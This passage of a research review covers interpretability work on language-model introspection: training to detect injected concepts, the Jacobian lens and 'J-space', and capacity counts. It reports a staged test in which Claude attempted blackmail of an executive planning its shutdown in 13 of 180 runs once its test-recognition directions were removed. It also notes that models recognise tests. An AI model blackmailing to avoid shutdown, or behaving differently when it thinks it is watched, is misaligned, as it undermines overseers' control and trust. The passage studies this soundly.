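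Fine-tuning made Gemma 2 9B worse at other tasks. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying only half of the change to the weights brought the scores back up to 70.9% and 78.1%, but detection dropped to 43%. Damage from the fine-tuning itself is a more likely explanation for these losses than limited width, even though the small digit classifiers also became worse at recognising digits when they had to predict their own activations. The Qwen models lost much less, including the one with the same width as Gemma 2 9B.

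The trained ability was also narrow. Fonseca Rivera and Africa calculated the concept directions for training by one method, then tested Gemma 2 9B on directions calculated by ten others. The model detected most injections whose directions were similar to those used in training, but almost none of the rest. Inside the model, different concepts gradually rotated towards one shared direction that signals an injection. The model had learned to recognise a particular kind of change, which is far from general access to its own state.

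The trained models could report an injection, but this did not help them resist it. When the researchers injected directions that favoured wrong answers to factual questions, all five models tested gave those answers more often after the training than before. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the reason is that the original models often produced nonsense under strong injections, while the trained ones stayed fluent.

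### What the experiments cannot separate

Nearly all of these experiments test a single change at a time. All three positions allow a model to represent one fact about itself in a state that can hold dozens of active features, so near-perfect detection after training does not show that a model could report 50 such facts at once. A width limit would appear only when many facts had to be active and readable together.

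"Training" also covers several causes. A model might already represent a fact but have learned not to mention it, as the results from removing the refusal direction suggest. It might carry the information but have no layer that converts it into an answer, which could explain Ferrara's results. Or training might build a new detector. Macar and colleagues found that the gates' characteristic response was much weaker in Gemma before its later training, so this later training seems to have developed part of the mechanism as well as changed how the model talks about itself.

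Models of different sizes also differ in depth, training data and how their developers taught them to answer, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of width. A better test would train otherwise similar models of several widths to name two, five or twenty concepts injected at once. If the number they could name levelled off despite more training, and levelled off higher in the wider models, width would be the likely limit. If the number kept rising with training at a fixed width, the models would not yet have reached that limit. Injected concepts also differ from the states a model produces itself. Experiments with directions linked to particular words come closer to measuring how many of those states a model can report.

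## How much the reportable part of a language model holds at once

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool that lists the concepts a model could report from its own processing, without injecting any. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), they used it on several Claude models and found about 25 word-linked directions active at a time, which probably stand for only a handful of separate ideas.

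### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The tool is the Jacobian lens. For every token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say that token, either next or later in the text. At each layer it works as follows:

1. Run the model on a passage and choose a token position. Calculate how a tiny change to each of the *d* numbers there would change each of the *d* numbers in the final state, at that position and at all later ones. This *d* × *d* table of effects is a Jacobian.
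2. Average the tables over many positions in 1,000 passages.
3. Multiply the average by the weights that the model uses in its final step to score every possible token. The result has one row per token, and each row is that token's direction.
4. To read a state, measure how far it lies along every token's direction and rank the tokens.

In a single passage, a direction might make the model output "eight" only because the passage asks about legs. Averaging over 1,000 unrelated passages mostly cancels such effects, leaving the directions that generally dispose the model to output a word, whether or not it is about to do so.

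Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the text nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model answered "6". *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, reports a similar lens reading from the small open model Gemma 3 4B, where "spiders" ranked first at layers 22 to 24 of 34.

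A vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the tokens' directions overlap, and a combination of enough of them could reproduce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sparse combinations. They define the J-space as the set of states that a few token directions, usually no more than 25, can produce with non-negative weights. If the model stores its features in superposition, the J-space covers only the features that have a word attached. Any state then splits into a J-space part, which is the closest sparse combination of token directions, and a remainder.

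### How many directions and how many ideas

Gurnee and colleagues counted the active directions by rebuilding the model's states from token directions. They kept adding directions until the next one improved the match by less than a random direction would. The count was near zero in the first third of the layers. It levelled off at a median of about 25 in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, though it varied with the text.

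Those 25 directions explained at most 10% more of the variance in the state than random directions did. As *J-Space* points out, this figure does not mean they take up a tenth of the dimensions or carry a tenth of the information. Variance measures how large a signal is, and later layers can amplify a small one. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward block amplified token directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones.

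Twenty-five directions do not necessarily represent 25 ideas. To count ideas, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words separated by commas and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any of the middle layers.

When the words in the list were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had read were present at any comma. This number stayed the same as the list grew because older words dropped out. Only one or two words were present at any single layer, so the model held about six by keeping different words at different layers.

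Lists from one category gave a very different result. After the single word "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Within a few words, nearly all 80 members of a category were present, including those the model had not read yet. The model could not have been remembering the unread words, so it seems to represent the category through its members. When a list changed from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

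| What the researchers counted | Number present at one token position |
|---|---|
| Active token directions, at one middle layer | About 25 |
| Unrelated list words, at one middle layer | 1 or 2 |
| Unrelated list words, across the middle layers | About 6 |
| Words from one category, across the middle layers | Nearly all 80 |

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the J-space as holding a few dozen *concepts*. The list experiments suggest that the J-space holds fewer concepts than that, and that "a few dozen *directions*" would be more accurate.

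The difference is large in bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, identifying 25 unrelated words would take about 330 bits, six would take about 90, and two would take about 32. The sparse state in the running example carries about 800 bits. If the list results are typical, the reportable part of a state at one layer carries much less information than one would expect from the number of active directions.

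The list experiments did not require the model to keep the words active, however, because attention could retrieve any word from its original position. They therefore show how much a model holds when it reads a list, which may be less than it could hold if a task required it.

In a second experiment, which did place demands on the model, Gurnee and colleagues asked it to copy a sentence while concentrating on two other things. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, coexisted easily. At tokens where one was present, the other was present 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if they did not affect each other. But when the model had to think about citrus fruits and also work out 3² − 2, the two appeared at the same token only 9% of the time, compared with an expected 29%.

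The model used different tokens for the two tasks. The fruits still appeared somewhere in the sentence almost as often as before, but the answer to the sum appeared in only 72% of trials, down from 95%. A model that had to keep track of a fact about itself during a calculation might face the same conflict and calculate less accurately.

### Whether this part controls what the model reports

A small part of the state could still be unimportant for reports. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each concept using Lindsey's method from the injection experiments. They split each direction into its J-space part, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder.

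They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item from the same category, using only one part of the concept at a time and making every change the same size. A swap succeeded if the new item reached the model's five most likely answers:

| What they swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The J-space part of the concept | 59% |
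| The remainder | 5% |
| The token directions themselves | 88% |

Even the 5% seems to have depended on the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant token directions at their original values, so that later layers could not write the new concept there, swapping the remainder had no effect.

Some of this advantage follows from the method, which selects directions for their effect on what the model says. Tests of reasoning give stronger evidence, because the method doesn't guarantee that the same directions carry unspoken steps. Gurnee and colleagues used 90 questions with a hidden step, like the one about the spider, and found a direction for each hidden concept without using the lens. Swapping the part of this direction inside the J-space changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, or 6% when they held the J-space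 fixed.

The rest of the state contains plenty of information that the model uses without being ready to report it. When Claude continues a text with lines of fixed length, it breaks them in about the right place, so it must track how many characters it has written. No number appears in the J-space during this. But when a user asks how long the line is, numbers appear there, and changing them changes the answer, in one case from 46 to 65. The same change had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

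The limit on the J-space therefore restricts what the model can report or reason with flexibly at one moment, but it is little evidence of how much the model knows. The line-length experiment also shows that a model can bring a fact into the J-space when a question requires it.

### What the J-space contains about the model itself

Some words in the J-space describe the model or what it is doing. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrated its stream of consciousness, "thinking" ranked in the top ten at 58% of the positions and layers that Gurnee and colleagues checked, "feeling" at 17% and "conscious" at 7%. When the model copied a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" appeared with "thoughts", "imagine" and "focused".

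Words like these are weak evidence of a self-model. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active token directions at each position, Claude's descriptions of both its own experience and an imagined person's feelings became flat and mechanical. The J-space seems to support language about experience in general.

Comparing the model before and after its training as an assistant gives better evidence, since both versions had learned from ordinary text. Three signs of self-monitoring were much stronger after that training:

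- **Playing a character.** When the model played a character other than Claude, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared as its turn began. Neither word ranked highly when it answered as itself.
- **Acting against its preferences.** The researchers began the model's answer for it by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, although the model went on to defend the option in 88% of cases.
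- **Failing to suppress a thought.** The researchers told the model not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% before the training.

The second result is the most useful for the question of self-representation, because the J-space held a fact about the model's own preferences that its answer did not reveal. The third is harder to interpret because the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the words could be a reaction to the instruction.

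The J-space also contains signs that a model recognises a test. In a staged scenario, Claude could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space as it read the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which Claude called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before the removal. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic invited to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), cautions that the removal may have worked partly by stopping the model from writing words such as "test", which would then have affected the rest of its reasoning.

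These examples show that the J-space can hold several kinds of fact about the model, but nobody has counted how many it can hold at once. Counting words would not be enough, because at the start of a response the lens often shows "AI", "assistant", "bot" and "chat", which are four directions for what is probably one fact.

### Whether the limit comes from width

The figure of about 25 is close to the 37 active features that simple linear readouts could separate in the running example, but this may be a coincidence. The limit of 37 is for a width of 4,096, and Anthropic has not published the widths of its models. By the same rule, a limit of 25 would correspond to a width of about 2,760.

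The two numbers also measure different things. Readouts begin to make errors at the limit of 37, whereas the count of 25 stops when another token direction does no better than a random one. The count would therefore miss weakly active words even if later layers could read them.

The rest of the state makes the comparison even harder. Suppose 25 equally strong features account for a tenth of the variance, and the other nine tenths consist of similar features in random directions. The state would contain the equivalent of 250 active features, and linear readouts would need about 27,600 dimensions to separate them. Either the models are very wide or, more plausibly, much of the rest of the state does not interfere in this way. It could lie along a few very strong directions, like those Delisle and Tan found in open models, and later layers could easily filter those directions out.

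The list experiment doesn't clearly point to interference either. If the only limit were the number of directions that later layers can read, 25 unrelated words should fit as well as 25 animals. But each word may also activate related words, as "shark" did. If every idea activates a dozen related words, two ideas would fill 25 places. The limit would then depend on how the model represents an idea as well as on the model's width.

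Experiments on open models could settle this, since their widths are public and making the lens takes little text. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten passages worked almost as well as 1,000. Nanda and two colleagues made a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages and reproduced some of the main results, though swaps had a weak effect on verbal reports and the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. They did not report repeating the capacity measurements. If the number of active directions rose in proportion to width across similar models, interference would be a likely cause.

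### What a list of words can miss

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory that inspired the study, think 25 overstates the capacity. Their theory holds that the brain has a limited store whose contents are available to many processes at once. Most estimates of human working memory capacity are only three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache argue that many of the 25 words are redundant or describe different aspects of one thing, so the J-space may be closer to a single "state of mind" than to dozens of separate contents. They take the later list results, one or two ideas per layer and about six in total, as support.

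They also suggest that superposition lets sparse concepts share dimensions without interference. This can be true for an ideal decoder, but not for simple linear readouts. They describe the evidence on self-monitoring as preliminary and propose checking whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge. Confidence would be a good place to start, since researchers have already traced it through Gemma 3 27B with other methods.

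Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study AI consciousness raise the opposite concern, that the lens may count too few concepts because it can identify only those with single-token names. They also question whether the reportable representations belong to one shared store. If different groups of these representations reach later layers by separate routes, there may be no single capacity to measure.

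Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. "Blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black", and some readings make no sense to people. It is also unclear whether the early layers lack reportable content or the lens fails to detect it. The most serious limitation for a self-model is that the lens lists words without the relations between them. "Unsure", "date" and "author" could indicate uncertainty about the date, the author or both.

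Methods that produce phrases can recover some of these relations. In what Gurnee and colleagues call the oracle lens, a language model proposes short phrases, a second model turns each phrase into a direction, and the system tries to rebuild the original state from a weighted sum of those directions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read the time stamp on an email announcing that an AI system would be wiped, one of the phrases was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". A list containing "shutdown" and "death" would not show whose deletion it was.

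On average, these phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in the model's states, after a rescaling that makes every direction vary equally. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10% for single words, which Gurnee and colleagues measured in a different model and without the rescaling. Still, the result suggests that single words miss much of what a model could express.

Natural language autoencoders turn a state into a written description, then try to rebuild the whole state from that description alone. Their reconstructions are considerably more accurate than the oracle lens's. But because the two halves of the system train together, the half that rebuilds the state can learn to use details of the wording that do not describe the state accurately. A good reconstruction therefore does not show how much of the state an accurate description could convey.

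Natural language autoencoders give a rare estimate of how often a particular fact about the model itself is active. Anthropic's researchers applied them at about 94,000 points where Claude Opus 4.6 began a turn during automated audits. The resulting descriptions indicated an unspoken belief that the situation was a test at only 198 of these points, or 0.2%. This count excludes cases where the model openly said it was being tested, and the descriptions may be wrong. Still, the low count suggests that a model need not keep "I am being tested" active throughout a test, which would leave more room for other facts.

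### Which position the measurements favour

These results best fit the view that a compressed self-model is enough. The reportable part of the state is small and seems to hold only a few ideas at a time, but it influences reports and reasoning far more than its size would suggest. Claude can also bring in a fact, such as the length of a line, when it needs it, so a self-model would not have to keep all its facts active at once.

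Some evidence also supports the optimistic position. The J-space has more directions than dimensions and uses only a few of those directions at a time, which is how superposition is supposed to save room. If Claude can retrieve facts about itself the way it retrieves the length of a line, it could store hundreds of them outside the J-space and still report any one when asked. Nobody has yet tested whether it can retrieve facts about itself this way.
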